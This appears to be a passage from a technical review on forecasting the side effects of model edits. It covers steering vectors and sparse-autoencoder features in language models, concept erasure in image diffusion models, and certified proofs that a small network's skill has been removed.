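If α is small, the later terms are negligible, so

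change in feature j ≈ α∇φⱼ(h)ᵀd

The gradient ∇φⱼ(h) measures how sensitive the feature is to each coordinate of h. The estimate depends on both the steering direction and the affected feature's gradient, so the estimated effect of steering one feature on another can differ from the estimated effect in reverse.

Suppose thoroughness has the steering direction (1, 0) and the sensitivity (1, −0.5), while disclosing uncertainty has the steering direction (0, 1) and the sensitivity (0.5, 1). At α = 1, steering towards thoroughness raises disclosure by 0.5, but steering towards disclosure lowers thoroughness by 0.5. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0, so the usual check would predict no side effect in either case.

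The estimate can fail when a feature is off, because its gradient is then zero even if a large enough push would switch it on.

### A forecast from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues replace the gradient with two quantities learned from 1,288–2,039 ordinary responses per model. One is a probe for each behaviour, a vector rⱼ that predicts the behaviour's rating from the activations four or five layers after the steered layer. The other is a matrix W, fitted by ridge regression, that predicts the activations at that later layer from those at the steered one. The forecast is

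predicted effect of i on j = rⱼᵀWvᵢ

Wvᵢ is the predicted form of the steering vector at the later layer, and the probe rⱼ measures how much of behaviour j it contains. Wᵀrⱼ plays the role of the gradient in the first-order estimate. The method needs only a probe for the target behaviour, so it also covers behaviours that nobody has managed to steer.

To test the method, the researchers held out one steered behaviour at a time and forecast all its side effects. They scored only the 37–46 targets that the probes recognized well in unsteered text. The table gives the average rank correlation between forecast and measured effects.

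| Method | What it requires | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | steering vectors | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Cosine similarity, corrected for normal variation in activations | steering vectors and unsteered text | 0.244 | 0.274 | 0.248 |
| Probe without W | unsteered text | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| Probe with W | unsteered text | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
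| Average effect on each target | measured side effects of other vectors | 0.262 | 0.191 | 0.150 |
| Effects of the most similar vector | measured side effects of other vectors | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |
| Highest score that measurement noise allows | – | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

The forecast beat cosine similarity in every model but fell far short of what was possible. Copying the measured side effects of the most similar vector worked considerably better, but it requires resource-intensive measurements first. When Ong and colleagues scored all 67 targets, the forecast's correlations fell to 0.22, 0.30 and 0.27.

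The method also did not rely on unsteered text alone, because the regularization strength for W was chosen by checking which setting best forecast the measured side effects of the other behaviours. With a fixed setting, the correlations were 0.27, 0.33 and 0.35. W then gave no advantage over the probe alone in Gemma-3-12B, although the forecast still beat raw cosine similarity.

### Getting the sign right

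Ong and colleagues also checked whether the forecast got the sign right for the 10% of side effects it ranked largest. It did for 68%, 78% and 71% of them in the three models, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign.

This is clearly better than guessing, but not better than cosine similarity, which was right for 66%, 75% and 67% of the tenth of effects it ranked highest. When Ong and colleagues compared the two on cases both could score, the forecast was ahead by one to four percentage points, and none of these differences was statistically reliable. Cosine similarity therefore ranks side effects poorly but predicts the sign of its top-ranked effects about as well as the forecast does. The forecast's practical advantage is that it also covers targets with no working steering vector to compare, which accounted for 19–28% of the effects it flagged.

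The forecast was most accurate for side effects that turned out to be large. When it flagged one of the largest tenth of effects, it predicted the sign correctly at least 90% of the time, but it flagged only about a fifth of them.

The largest side effects are easier to find if you know which behaviours generally shift. When Ong and colleagues picked the five behaviours with the largest average shifts, 42–54% of the picks were among the largest side effects, compared with 25–34% of the forecast's picks. A sensible procedure would use past measurements to choose which behaviours to test and the forecast to guess the direction of each shift.

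### Predicting which features steer cleanly

In related work, Duan asks whether an editor can tell which sparse autoencoder features have fewer side effects without trying them all. Duan steered 300 features in each of four models (GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B) by adding each feature's direction at the last token of short Wikipedia passages.

Two measurements describe how cleanly a feature steers. Stability is the average cosine similarity between the change in the model's output scores on each passage and the average change over all passages. It is high if the feature has a similar effect on every passage. Collateral is the number of features in a later layer whose activation changes by more than 0.05.

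The predictors come from properties of the feature before steering:

- Decoder geometry includes the length of the feature's direction and its "crowding", which is how similar it is to its nearest neighbours. By the first-order estimate, a push along a crowded direction should also affect the neighbours.
- Co-activation measures how many other features tend to be active at the same time.
- The direct effect on output scores is what the direction would do to the next-token scores if no later layer responded.
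- Frequency and magnitude, the two baselines, measure how often the feature is active and how strongly.

Duan fitted a ridge regression to the measured results for four-fifths of the features, predicted the results for the rest, and repeated this until every feature had a prediction. The next table gives rank correlations between predicted and measured values for three of the models.

| Predictors | GPT-2: stability | GPT-2: collateral | Pythia: stability | Pythia: collateral | Gemma: stability | Gemma: collateral |
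|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.09 | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Magnitude | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Geometry | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Co-activation | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Direct effect on output scores | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.38 | −0.04 |
| Everything except magnitude | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

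In Llama-3.1-8B, the full set without magnitude reached 0.45 for stability and 0.63 for collateral, while geometry alone reached 0.37 and 0.54. Averaged over eight measures of side effects, the full set beat frequency by 0.39 in GPT-2, 0.42 in Pythia, 0.19 in Gemma and 0.45 in Llama. It beat magnitude by 0.25 in GPT-2, 0.30 in Pythia, 0.18 in Gemma and 0.39 in Llama.

Some of this success might come from predicting how strong a feature's effect is, because a stronger push changes everything more. For stability, Duan checked this by removing the part of the correlation that effect size and natural activation could explain. A clear correlation remained in GPT-2 (0.56), Pythia (0.49) and Llama (0.37), and a weaker one in Gemma (0.24). Duan did not run this check on the collateral correlations in the table, and the best predictor of collateral in Pythia, the direct effect on output scores, is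 a measure of strength.

A screening test addressed the problem by dividing collateral by the size of the effect on the output. Duan trained the regression on some features, ranked others from cleanest to messiest, and steered both ends of the ranking on new passages. The outcome differed in each model:

- In GPT-2, the features ranked as clean were more stable (0.61 against 0.54) and had 13% less collateral, though the collateral result did not survive the strictest statistical correction.
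- In Pythia, they were more stable (0.88 against 0.80), but collateral was about the same. The high correlation in the table had therefore come at least partly from strength.
- In Llama, they had about a quarter less collateral, with no reliable difference in stability.
- In Gemma, they had 4% less collateral and were no more stable.

These comparisons are between the features ranked best and worst, but someone editing a model would want to know whether screening beats picking features at random. In GPT-2 and Pythia, screening did beat random selection on stability. In Gemma, the features ranked as clean had about as much collateral as random ones (0.433 and 0.434), so the screen identified bad features but not especially good ones.

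Duan's forecast also requires more preparation than Ong and colleagues' does. Duan fits the regression to side effects measured in the same model, so anyone editing a new model would first have to steer a few hundred of its features.

### Timing in diffusion language models

A diffusion language model writes over many denoising steps, so one must also choose when to steer. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) recorded when the sparse-autoencoder features for sentiment, topic and style became active during ordinary generation in LLaDA, Dream and two smaller models, MDLM and SEDD. In MDLM, the topic features completed half their growth after 2% of the steps, and the sentiment features after 23%.

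Steering equally at every step should therefore waste effort and damage the text. To derive how much, let sₜ be the gain in the attribute per unit of steering at step t, and let ½cₜαₜ² be the damage, measured as the change in the model's output probabilities. The best schedule maximizes the total gain Σsₜαₜ for a fixed total damage. Setting the derivative of the gain minus a multiple of the damage to zero gives

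αₜ ∝ sₜ/cₜ

Compared with constant steering that does the same damage, the best schedule increases the gain by a factor ρ, where

ρ² = (Σsₜ²/cₜ)(Σcₜ) / (Σsₜ)²

If steering has equal side effects at two steps, and the gains per unit are 3 and 1, ρ² is 10 × 2/16 = 1.25, so the best schedule achieves about 12% more than steering equally at both steps. If both gains are 2, ρ is 1 and the best schedule has no advantage. Adaptive steering, which concentrates on certain steps, should therefore help most when an attribute forms within a few steps.

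Nobody can observe sₜ and cₜ directly, so Zhou and colleagues used the growth of the features as a substitute. They divided generation into eight blocks and calculated how concentrated each attribute's growth was. They predicted that, within each model, adaptive steering would improve text quality more for attributes with more concentrated growth. The predicted order was correct in MDLM, SEDD and LLaDA. In Dream the rank correlation was 0.5, which they attribute to the three attributes having very similar timing.

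Three attributes can be ranked in only six ways, so a perfect rank correlation in one model means little. Perfect correlations in three models are better evidence, since they would happen by chance only about once in 216 tries. But the result depends on how quality is measured. Zhou and colleagues used perplexity for MDLM and SEDD, but used a language model's fluency ratings for LLaDA because repetitive text had made perplexity misleading there. Their fluency ratings for MDLM and SEDD rank the attributes differently than perplexity does, and using those ratings would have given a rank correlation of 0.5 in both models.

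The adaptive steering schedule gave better text than constant steering in 82% of comparisons where both controlled the attribute equally well.

### Interference between attributes

Steering sentiment, topic and style together creates another kind of side effect, in which each attribute disturbs the others. Zhou and colleagues derived a limit on the overlap between the changes that two attributes make to the residual stream. It uses only the directions of the selected features, so an editor can calculate it before steering. If G₁₂ contains the dot products between the two attributes' feature directions, and G₁₁ and G₂₂ those within each attribute, then

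|cosine between the two changes| ≤ σmax(G₁₂) / √(σmin(G₁₁)σmin(G₂₂))

where σmax and σmin are the largest and smallest singular values, which measure the most and the least that a matrix can stretch a vector. The bound holds only if the attributes share no features.

In 36 of the 42 combinations of model, layer and attribute pair, the bound was 1 or more, which rules out nothing because a cosine cannot exceed 1. The actual overlap was usually small, with an average cosine of 0.12, which fell to 0.06 after Zhou and colleagues removed shared features.

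Even so, steering changed attributes it was not aimed at, by up to 57 percentage points with constant steering in MDLM. Zhou and colleagues point out that attributes can interact in later layers and that some, such as positive sentiment and formality, occur together in ordinary text. As with the cosine check for refusal, nearly perpendicular changes did not guarantee separate effects on behaviour.

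Adaptive steering reduced the largest shift in MDLM to 33 points. This fits the idea that steering harms an attribute most while it is forming. The adaptive schedule also steers less in total at a given maximum strength, which might explain part of the reduction.

### Mechanism or statistical regularity?

Ong and colleagues forecast side effects by estimating how a steering vector changes as it passes through the network and measuring what arrives. They make the estimate with W, a regression on ordinary activations, rather than calculating it from the weights of the layers in between, so the forecasts are less mechanistic than they look. W also improved on the probe alone by more in Qwen2.5-7B, where it predicted only 52% of the variance in later activations, than in Gemma-3-12B, where it predicted 92%.

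Another experiment suggests that the probes limited the forecasts more than W did. Ong and colleagues steered the model, recorded the true change in the later activations, and gave the probes that change in place of W's prediction. The correlation rose only from 0.39 to 0.45 in Gemma-3-12B and fell slightly in the other two models. When they refitted the probes to measured side effects, the correlations rose to 0.65–0.70. The steered activations therefore contained much more information about the side effects than the original probes extracted. Those probes had learned which activations accompany a behaviour in ordinary text, and those activations may not be the ones that produce it.

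Duan's results are also closer to a statistical regularity. Crowding was the best single predictor of collateral in GPT-2, as the first-order estimate would suggest, but the direct effect on output scores was the best in Pythia and Llama. Duan concludes that the method transferred between models but the mechanism did not. Fitting a new regression worked to some extent in every model, but no single property of a feature explained side effects in all of them. Even within Llama, the benefit of screening changed when Duan replaced the autoencoders with ones four times as wide. The predictors still beat both baselines, but screening improved stability instead of reducing collateral.

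The measured side effects also differed between models. The pattern of elaboration and terseness appeared in all three models that Ong and colleagues steered, but the behaviours with the most side effects varied. Side effects on safety behaviours mostly fell outside that pattern in the Gemma models but largely followed it in Qwen. An editor who found in Gemma that making answers longer hardly affects safety could therefore not have assumed the same for Qwen. The largest model steered in these experiments has 12 billion parameters, so it is also unclear how well the methods would work in the much larger models that companies deploy.

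A more mechanistic forecast would calculate the gradient in the first-order estimate directly from the network, for each target and prompt. Duan used the estimate only to motivate the choice of predictors, and Ong and colleagues replaced the gradient with regressions. Comparing forecasts from the calculated gradient with forecasts from those regressions, on the same side effects, would show how much knowing the network's computation improves prediction.

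## Can the damage from erasing a visual concept be foreseen?

Someone who erases a concept from an image generator wants the model to keep drawing everything else as well as it did. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha et al., 2025) tested four methods of erasing "cup" from Stable Diffusion v1.4. Afterwards, a classifier recognized a cup in 8–10% of the images made from cup prompts, down from 92%. But recognition of wine glasses also fell, from 91% to 41–47%.

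Two of the four methods, UCE and RECE, are training-free and closed-form. RECE makes the same kind of edit as UCE, then searches for prompt vectors that still produce the concept and removes their effect too. MACE combines closed-form edits with small trained matrices, and SPM inserts adapters that block the concept. All four damaged images of wine glasses about equally, so gradient training is not the cause.

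### Close concepts and unexpected ones

Saha and colleagues built a benchmark from 79 everyday objects, each described in 64 ways by size, colour and material, such as "small red wooden car". They compared the damage to each concept with two measures of how close it is to the erased concept, both of which an editor can calculate from the words alone. One is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the two phrases, and the other is the number of attributes that differ. With all six methods they tested, including the fine-tuned ESD and AdvUnlearn, concepts closer to the erased one lost more accuracy. They report this trend but don't use it to predict the damage to new concepts.

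Some of the reported examples don't fit the trend. The models could no longer draw a green handbag after "green broccoli" was erased, or a red clock after "large bed" was erased, even though the clock shares neither an object type nor an attribute with the bed. These are individual images, so the failures may be due to chance.

Judging by meaning can also lead one to expect damage that doesn't occur. When Saha and colleagues erased "vehicle" and then asked for particular kinds of vehicle, the classifier still recognized a vehicle in 94% of the images with UCE and 95% with RECE, compared with 96% before the edit. Erasing "cup" did far more harm to wine glasses than erasing "vehicle" did to these kinds of vehicle, even though a wine glass is not a cup.

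Erasing an object can also cause its attributes to appear on other objects in the prompt. If "bench" has been erased and someone asks for a wooden bench and a bird, the model may draw a wooden bird. The other object wrongly took on the attribute in 35% of images before any edit, 52% after UCE and 57% after RECE. Similarity between the two objects is probably a poor predictor of this error, because they only need to appear in the same prompt.

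### Damage by type of relation

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduced EraseBench, which sorts the concepts at risk by how they relate to the erased one. The table gives the percentage of images in which CLIP still recognized the related concept.

| Method | How it edits | Similar objects (cat, tiger) | Similar artists (Degas, Cassatt) | Linked pairs (sun, moon) |
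|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.0 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| UCE | closed-form | 82.7 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| MACE | closed-form and trained | 66.4 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
| ESD | fine-tuned | 65.9 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | fine-tuned | 64.3 | 27.4 | 64.6 |
| Receler | trained extra layers | 65.4 | 22.8 | 57.5 |

Similar artists lost the largest share of their original accuracy with every method, which is consistent with the spillover from Rembrandt to Caravaggio in the CAD experiments. EraseBench also tests members of the same category, such as goldfish and guppies, where accuracy fell from 92.1% to 66.9% with MACE, 60.1% with AdvUnlearn and 36.7% with Receler. An editor knows beforehand how the concepts are related and can use this to roughly forecast the damage, but the damage depends more on the choice of method.

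UCE looks almost harmless in the table, partly because it erased the least. CLIP still recognized the erased object in 41.8% of images after UCE, compared with 8.7% after AdvUnlearn. Recognition rates also don't capture some of the damage, because a tiger could come out misshapen but still be recognizable. After erasing "cat", Amara and colleagues used a model trained on human ratings to score how free from distortion images of related animals were. The score fell from 87.7 to 72.4 with UCE, about as far as with MACE (73.5) and AdvUnlearn (74.6).

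The benchmarks give conflicting results for unrelated concepts. Amara and colleagues found little or no effect on them. Saha and colleagues report that average accuracy on concepts other than the erased one, most of which were unrelated to it, fell from 92% to 67% with UCE and to 58% with RECE. Prompts that combine several attributes may be easier to disrupt, which could explain the difference, but neither benchmark tests this.

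### Measuring overlap inside the model

Erasing one concept may damage another because the model represents the two in similar ways. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) measure this similarity in the unedited model, so it can be computed before any erasure.

They run Stable Diffusion v1.4 on the same 50 prompts for each concept, changing only the concept's name. Halfway through denoising, they record the output of a cross-attention layer in the middle of the network and average it over the image, which gives one vector per prompt. The target's neighbours are the related concepts whose vectors, averaged over the prompts, lie closest to its own. For "horse", these are pony, mare, donkey, stallion, foal, zebra and mule.

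The median distance between pairs of horse vectors serves as a radius. The entanglement of "horse" is the share of its vectors that have a neighbour's vector within that radius:

κ = (horse vectors with a neighbour's vector within the radius) / (all horse vectors)

If 40 of the 50 horse vectors had one, κ would be 0.8. The reported values are 0.27 for castle, 0.77 for cat, 0.81 for horse, 0.82 for bear and 0.89 for dog. With 50 vectors, κ can only be a multiple of 0.02, so most of these values must involve more samples or averaging that the description leaves out.

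The values also depend on the step and layer at which they are measured. Castle scores 0.27 at step 25 of 50 but 0.77 at step 10, level with the animals. In one later layer, castle (0.39) is slightly more entangled than cat (0.36). The ranking of the concepts is steadier than the values, and Wang and colleagues base their claims on the ranking.

### The claimed limit

Wang and colleagues argue that overlap makes some damage unavoidable, whatever the method. To stop the model from drawing horses, an edit has to move the activations that lead to horses. Suppose that the probability of a horse changes by at most L for each unit that the activation moves. If the edit must lower this probability from 1 to ε, it has to move the activation by at least (1 − ε)/L. A share κ of the horse region also belongs to other concepts, so their activations move too. If γ is the average movement that the editor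 is willing to allow for other concepts, then

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

Wang and colleagues estimate L at about 0.174 from pairs of slightly different prompts. Lowering the probability of a horse to 0.05 then requires a movement of at least 0.95/0.174, or about 5.5. With κ = 0.81, the activations of other concepts would have to move by at least 4.4 on average. For castle, the minimum would be only 1.5.

The proof makes a stronger assumption than the informal argument suggests. κ is a share of the horse region, but γ is an average over prompts for all the other concepts. If the horse region has a volume of 1 and shares 0.8 of it with the other concepts, which together fill a volume of 100, and their prompts are spread evenly, then only 0.8% of those prompts fall in the shared part. The proof assumes that at least 80% do. This could be roughly true of a few close neighbours, but not of everything else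 the model can draw.

Concepts that are close can also still be separable. If a horse has the activation (1, 0.1) and a donkey has (1, −0.1), their cosine distance is about 0.02, well within the radius of 0.15 used for "horse", so they count as overlapping. But the sign of the second number separates them, and an edit that responded to that sign could move one and leave the other alone. The proof excludes this on the grounds that the movement varies continuously, but a continuous movement can still shrink to zero between the two points. The formula is better read as a hypothesis about how damage grows with overlap than as a proven limit.

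### Does more overlap mean more damage?

To test the hypothesis, Wang and colleagues measured neighbour preservation. For each neighbour, they divided the classifier's accuracy after the edit by its accuracy before, then averaged the ratios. A score of 100% means the neighbours are, on average, as recognizable as before.

Each row of the next table comes from models in which only that target was erased. STEREO is a fine-tuning method that searches for prompt vectors that bring the erased concept back, then trains the model to suppress them. SAeUron is training-free and switches off sparse-autoencoder features while the model runs. The third column gives the number of neighbours that are examples of the target, such as a kitten when the target is a cat.

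| Target | κ | Neighbours that are kinds of the target | STEREO | ESD | SAeUron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 0 of 6 | 32.0% | 83.0% | not available |
| Cat | 0.77 | 1 of 5 | 27.6% | 87.4% | 85.6% |
| Horse | 0.81 | 4 of 7 | 14.7% | 81.1% | 82.5% |
| Bear | 0.82 | 4 of 5 | 13.8% | 58.0% | 63.5% |
| Dog | 0.89 | 5 of 5 | 1.8% | 93.5% | 4.3% |

With STEREO, preservation falls in the order that entanglement predicts. SAeUron follows the same order on the four targets it covers, but the sizes of the drops would have been hard to foresee. From horse to dog, κ rises by only 0.08, while preservation falls from 82.5% to 4.3%. ESD doesn't follow the order at all. The neighbours of "dog" were preserved best, partly because ESD erased dogs less thoroughly. Dogs still appeared in 25% of the images from prompts that named them.

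A more basic problem is that some neighbours in the third column are kinds of the target. The neighbours of "dog" are puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever. Anyone who wants a model to stop drawing dogs presumably wants it to stop drawing these too, so a preservation score of 1.8% is as much evidence of thorough erasure as of damage. Counting the neighbours that are kinds of the target also ranks the five targets exactly as κ does, and once the neighbours are known, it requires only a dictionary.

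Five further targets help to separate the two explanations, because nearly all their neighbours are kinds of the target. They are snake (κ = 0.37), fish (0.52), tree (0.63), butterfly (0.66) and car (0.83). Averaged over four fine-tuning methods, preservation again fell as κ rose, but only from 65.0% to 58.8%. Across all ten targets, the rank correlation between entanglement and average damage for these four methods is 0.83. It is 0.81 for STEREO alone and 0.15 for ESD alone. Entanglement therefore helps to predict damage, but how much it helps depends heavily on the method.

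Wang and colleagues also measured how far STEREO moved the neighbours' activations. The average was 76 for castle and 233 to 257 for the animals. These distances are close to proportional to κ, as the formula would suggest if STEREO did only the minimum damage, but they measured κ in a different layer. In the layer where they measured movement, castle and cat are about equally entangled (0.39 and 0.36), yet the neighbours of "cat" moved three times as far.

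Comparing Stable Diffusion v1.4 with a second model, SD-XL, gives no sign that κ captured a difference between them. Castle was much less entangled than cat in v1.4 but more entangled in SD-XL (0.72 against 0.65 for cat). ESD damaged the neighbours of "castle" more than those of "cat" in both models.

For UCE and RECE, Wang and colleagues report only averages over the five original targets, so it is still unknown whether entanglement predicts the damage from closed-form weight edits.

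### Can an editor protect the neighbours?

If overlap between concepts forces a trade-off between erasing the target and preserving other concepts, methods designed to protect those concepts should be able to shift the trade-off but not eliminate it. The next table shows averages over the five original targets (four for SAeUron). Erasure is the share of images from prompts naming the target that no longer show it.

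| Method | How it edits | Erasure | Neighbour preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | closed-form | 80.6% | 88.6% |
| RECE | closed-form | 99.4% | 56.1% |
| SEOT | changes the prompt vectors | 82.6% | 85.1% |
| SAFREE | filters the prompt vectors | 91.4% | 64.7% |
| SAeUron | switches off sparse features | 78.4% | 59.0% |
| ESD | fine-tuned | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| TRUST | fine-tuned, selected neurons only | 94.2% | 76.4% |
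| CPE | trained gates that protect other concepts | 99.6% | 71.9% |
| STEREO | fine-tuned | 99.8% | 18.0% |

None of the 13 methods that Wang and colleagues tested reached both 90% erasure and 80% preservation on average. The two closed-form methods show the trade-off between erasure and preservation, since RECE erases 19 points more than UCE but preserves 32 points less.

CPE and STEREO erase the target about equally well, but CPE preserves four times as much, so most of STEREO's damage was avoidable and not forced by the overlap between concepts. These results compare existing methods with each other, but they don't show how close any of them is to the best possible compromise between erasure and preservation.

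UCE can also take a list of concepts to preserve, which Wang and colleagues didn't use. Amara and colleagues studied the effect of such lists when erasing "cat". Unrelated entries (house, elephant and boat) didn't prevent distortions in images of similar animals. Adding tigers and panthers helped, though some distortion remained, and cats gradually reappeared as the list of similar animals grew. The choice of list therefore involves a tradeoff between erasing and preserving. The evidence consists of example images, so an editor can't use it to predict how much each protected concept will weaken the erasure.

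Sparse features might help if one of them responded only to horses. SAeUron switches off one feature per target. With "horse" erased, it preserved most of the neighbours, but 39.5% of prompts that only hinted at a horse, for example by mentioning a jockey and a racetrack, still produced one, compared with 75.5% for the unedited model. Switching off the "dog" feature also erased nearly all the other dog words. The horse feature was too narrow and the dog feature too broad, and κ didn't predict which problem would occur. A feature that matched its concept more exactly could improve on both, but the editor would have to test it against neighbours and indirect prompts to find out.

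Some targets can be erased with hardly any damage to their neighbours. SEOT erased castles from 98% of images and kept 98% of the neighbours' accuracy. In the per-target results, only castle and snake, the two least entangled targets, had any method that passed both thresholds. The most practical use of κ may be to check, before editing, whether a clean erasure is likely, but nobody has yet fixed a cutoff and tested it on new targets.

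### Words or internals?

Much of the forecast seems to come from the concepts' names. Text similarity shows which concepts are most at risk, and knowing which neighbours are kinds of the target is enough to rank the five original targets as well as κ does. But CLIP's text vectors are not entirely external to the model, because Stable Diffusion v1.4 has a CLIP text encoder.

Text vectors are less helpful for predicting damage in newer models. In SD-XL, Wang and colleagues found overlap between the text vectors of nine out of ten concepts, so overlap does little to distinguish safe targets from risky ones. In FLUX, they found no measurable overlap in the T5 encoder's vectors for any of five targets. Yet when they used ESD to erase dog, cat and castle from FLUX, preservation of neighbouring concepts fell to between 36% and 41%, while preservation of unrelated concepts stayed at or above 95%.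 Some of the entanglement must therefore arise after the text encoder. The internal measure also failed in FLUX, because an adapted version gave values near 1 even for unrelated pairs.

There is still no direct comparison of κ and text similarity as predictors of the same damage, though the measurements for individual neighbours would allow one. Vectors for "mare" cover 78% of the horse vectors, those for "zebra" cover 30% and those for "mule" only 22%. Judging by meaning, erasing "horse" should damage "mule" more than "zebra", because a mule has a horse for a parent. The vector coverage suggests slightly more damage to "zebra". Testing many such pairs with the same edit would show which predictor is better. With UCE, the ridge formula could provide a third prediction by giving the distance the edit shifts each neighbour's output in the edited layers.

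## Can the effect of an edit be guaranteed, by proof or by design?

The forecasts of side effects and damage were right more often than chance, but none was reliable in every case. Someone removing a dangerous ability may need a stronger guarantee, because a single prompt that brings the ability back can undo the benefit of removing it. Some researchers have therefore tried to prove what an edit does on every input in a region, and others have trained models so that later edits work well.

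### Proving that a skill is gone

Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, represent each skill by one output of a small network, which is positive when the skill is active. An edit has removed skill A over a region R if the edited network g satisfies

g_A(x) ≤ 0 for every input x in R

To preserve skill B, the edit must keep B's output positive where the skill should respond and at or below zero where it shouldn't.

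Uddin and colleagues prove such claims by searching for an exception. Their networks use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so each neuron has two linear cases. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once, checks whether any input in R violates the claim. If none does, the claim holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in R; otherwise, the solver returns a counterexample. They then enlarge R until the claim fails. The certified radius is the distance R can grow before that happens.

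Even when an edit provably removes a skill, the output can still depend on the information behind that skill. In one toy network with entangled skills, after an edit that provably removed skill A, changing the input that A depended on could still move A's output by up to 10, compared with 63 before the edit. A's output stayed below zero throughout.

Uddin and colleagues contrast their proofs with BlockCert, Andric's 2025 method. By their account, BlockCert bounds how far an edit moves the model's outputs on a finite set of prompts. This guarantee differs from theirs because the size of a change doesn't determine whether a skill survives. An edit that moves A's output from 10 to 5 leaves the skill in place, but a much smaller change to B's output, from 0.1 to −0.1, destroys it.

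### Why testing outputs is not enough

Suppose a tester checks skill A at inputs 0.002 apart, including 0.700 and 0.702. With ρ(z) standing for the larger of z and 0, three ReLU neurons can produce a tent-shaped function between those two tests:

tent(x) = β[ρ(x − c + w) − 2ρ(x − c) + ρ(x − c − w)]

The function is tent-shaped. It is 0 up to c − w, rises to βw at c, falls back to 0 at c + w and stays there. With c = 0.701, w = 0.0006 and β = 1,000, the tent is 0.6 high and fits between the two tests. If the output is otherwise −0.3, every test returns −0.3, but the output is positive in a band 0.0006 wide, so the skill remains there.

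Choosing each test in light of earlier answers doesn't help. If a deterministic procedure approves a properly edited model after a finite number of tests, someone could add a tent function between the tested points, high enough to restore the skill. The procedure would run the same tests, get the same answers and approve this model too. A deterministic procedure that uses only outputs must therefore either reject every edited model or approve some that still have the skill.

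Uddin and colleagues built such a case. Their edited network passed 40,401 tests on a grid and 300 random tests. The solver proved that the edit had preserved skill B, but it also found an input on which skill A survived.

Ordinary training also produced similar cases. Uddin and colleagues trained 80 networks for each number of inputs from two to five. None of the networks with two or three inputs had a hidden survivor, but three of the 160 with four or five inputs did. All three had passed a full grid, 1,000 random tests and the checks on skill B. Two million further random inputs never hit the surviving region, so it probably covers less than 1.5 millionths of the input space. A thousand random tests would miss a region of that size about 99.85% of the time.

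An ordinary user would be just as unlikely to hit such a region, but an attacker who can search the model's inputs might find it. Kowalczuk and colleagues used such a search to recover memorized images from image generators whose pruning had seemed successful.

The theorem assumes that the tester doesn't know how quickly the output can change. The tent in the example has a slope of 1,000. If the tester could establish from the weights that the slope never exceeds 300, the same tests would prove removal, because every point between them is within 0.001 of a test and the output could rise by at most 0.3. Such a grid becomes impossibly large with many inputs, but the example shows why access to the weights matters. The solver also needs the weights, though not an explanation of what they represent.

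### What steering does to the skill one wants to keep

For networks with one hidden layer, Uddin and colleagues derive the side effect of steering exactly. Suppose steering at strength s adds s × vⱼ to the input of neuron j, and let wⱼ be the weight from that neuron to skill B's output. Until a steered neuron switches on or off, B's output changes by

s × Σ vⱼwⱼ, summed over the neurons that were active before steering

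Suppose one neuron has an input of 2 and a weight of 1, and another has an input of −1 and a weight of −3. Only the first is active, so skill B's output is 2. If each unit of steering strength lowers the first input by 0.5 and raises the second by 0.5, the output initially falls by 0.5 per unit. At strength 2, the second neuron switches on and the output starts to fall by 2 per unit. Skill B is therefore lost at strength 2.5, not at 4 as extrapolating from weak steering would suggest.

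Each input activates its own set of neurons, so the slope and the breaking point differ between inputs, and even the slope's sign can differ. This could be one reason steering pushed the answers to some questions in the wrong direction in the chat models that Tan and colleagues studied, although the theorem doesn't cover networks that deep.

Ablation has no effect on skill B if none of the ablated neurons feeds B's output. In a network with one hidden layer, this follows from the definition. Steering that changes only those neurons is equally harmless to B, so the important difference between edits is which neurons they change. A steering vector computed from average activations usually changes many. In one toy network, such a vector reduced skill B's certified radius from 0.0996 to 0.0908 at strength 4 and to 0.0656 at strength 16, while ablation left the radius unchanged.

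Stronger suppression can also undo a successful removal. Uddin and colleagues give an example with three neurons whose inputs are always 1, 2 and 3. Their weights to skill A are 4, −4 and 2, the output includes a constant of −1, and a neuron with a negative input contributes nothing. Lowering all three inputs by 1 gives an output of −1, which removes the skill. Lowering them by 2 gives +1 and restores it, because the second neuron no longer counteracts the third. Anyone with the weights could calculate this beforehand.

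### From toy networks to a small transformer

The next table gives certified radii after ablation, except for the standard transformer, which needed a different edit. The radii can't be compared across rows because the networks have different kinds of input.

| Network | Size | Radius for the removed skill | Radius for the kept skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy network with separate skills | 2 inputs, 16 neurons | at least 0.6 | 0.0996 before, 0.0996 after |
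| Deeper network | 3 inputs, 2 hidden layers | at least 0.5 | 0.0938 before, 0.0742 after |
| Simplified transformer | 8 units wide, 2 heads | 0.0156 | 0.0344 before, 0.0125 after |
| Standard transformer | 64 units wide, 2 layers | 0.0091 | 0.0079 and 0.0098 after, for its two claims |

The exact result for one hidden layer didn't hold in the deeper networks, where ablation reduced the safety margin of the kept skill. Later layers respond to a missing component, as in language models when backup components compensate for an ablation.

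In the simplified transformer, one proof covered every possible sequence of tokens, as well as small changes to their embeddings. The exact method can't handle models much larger than this. A proof for a version with one head and six tokens took 230 seconds. With eight tokens, the method was too imprecise to give an answer, and with a width of 12 units, it timed out when the embeddings were allowed to vary.

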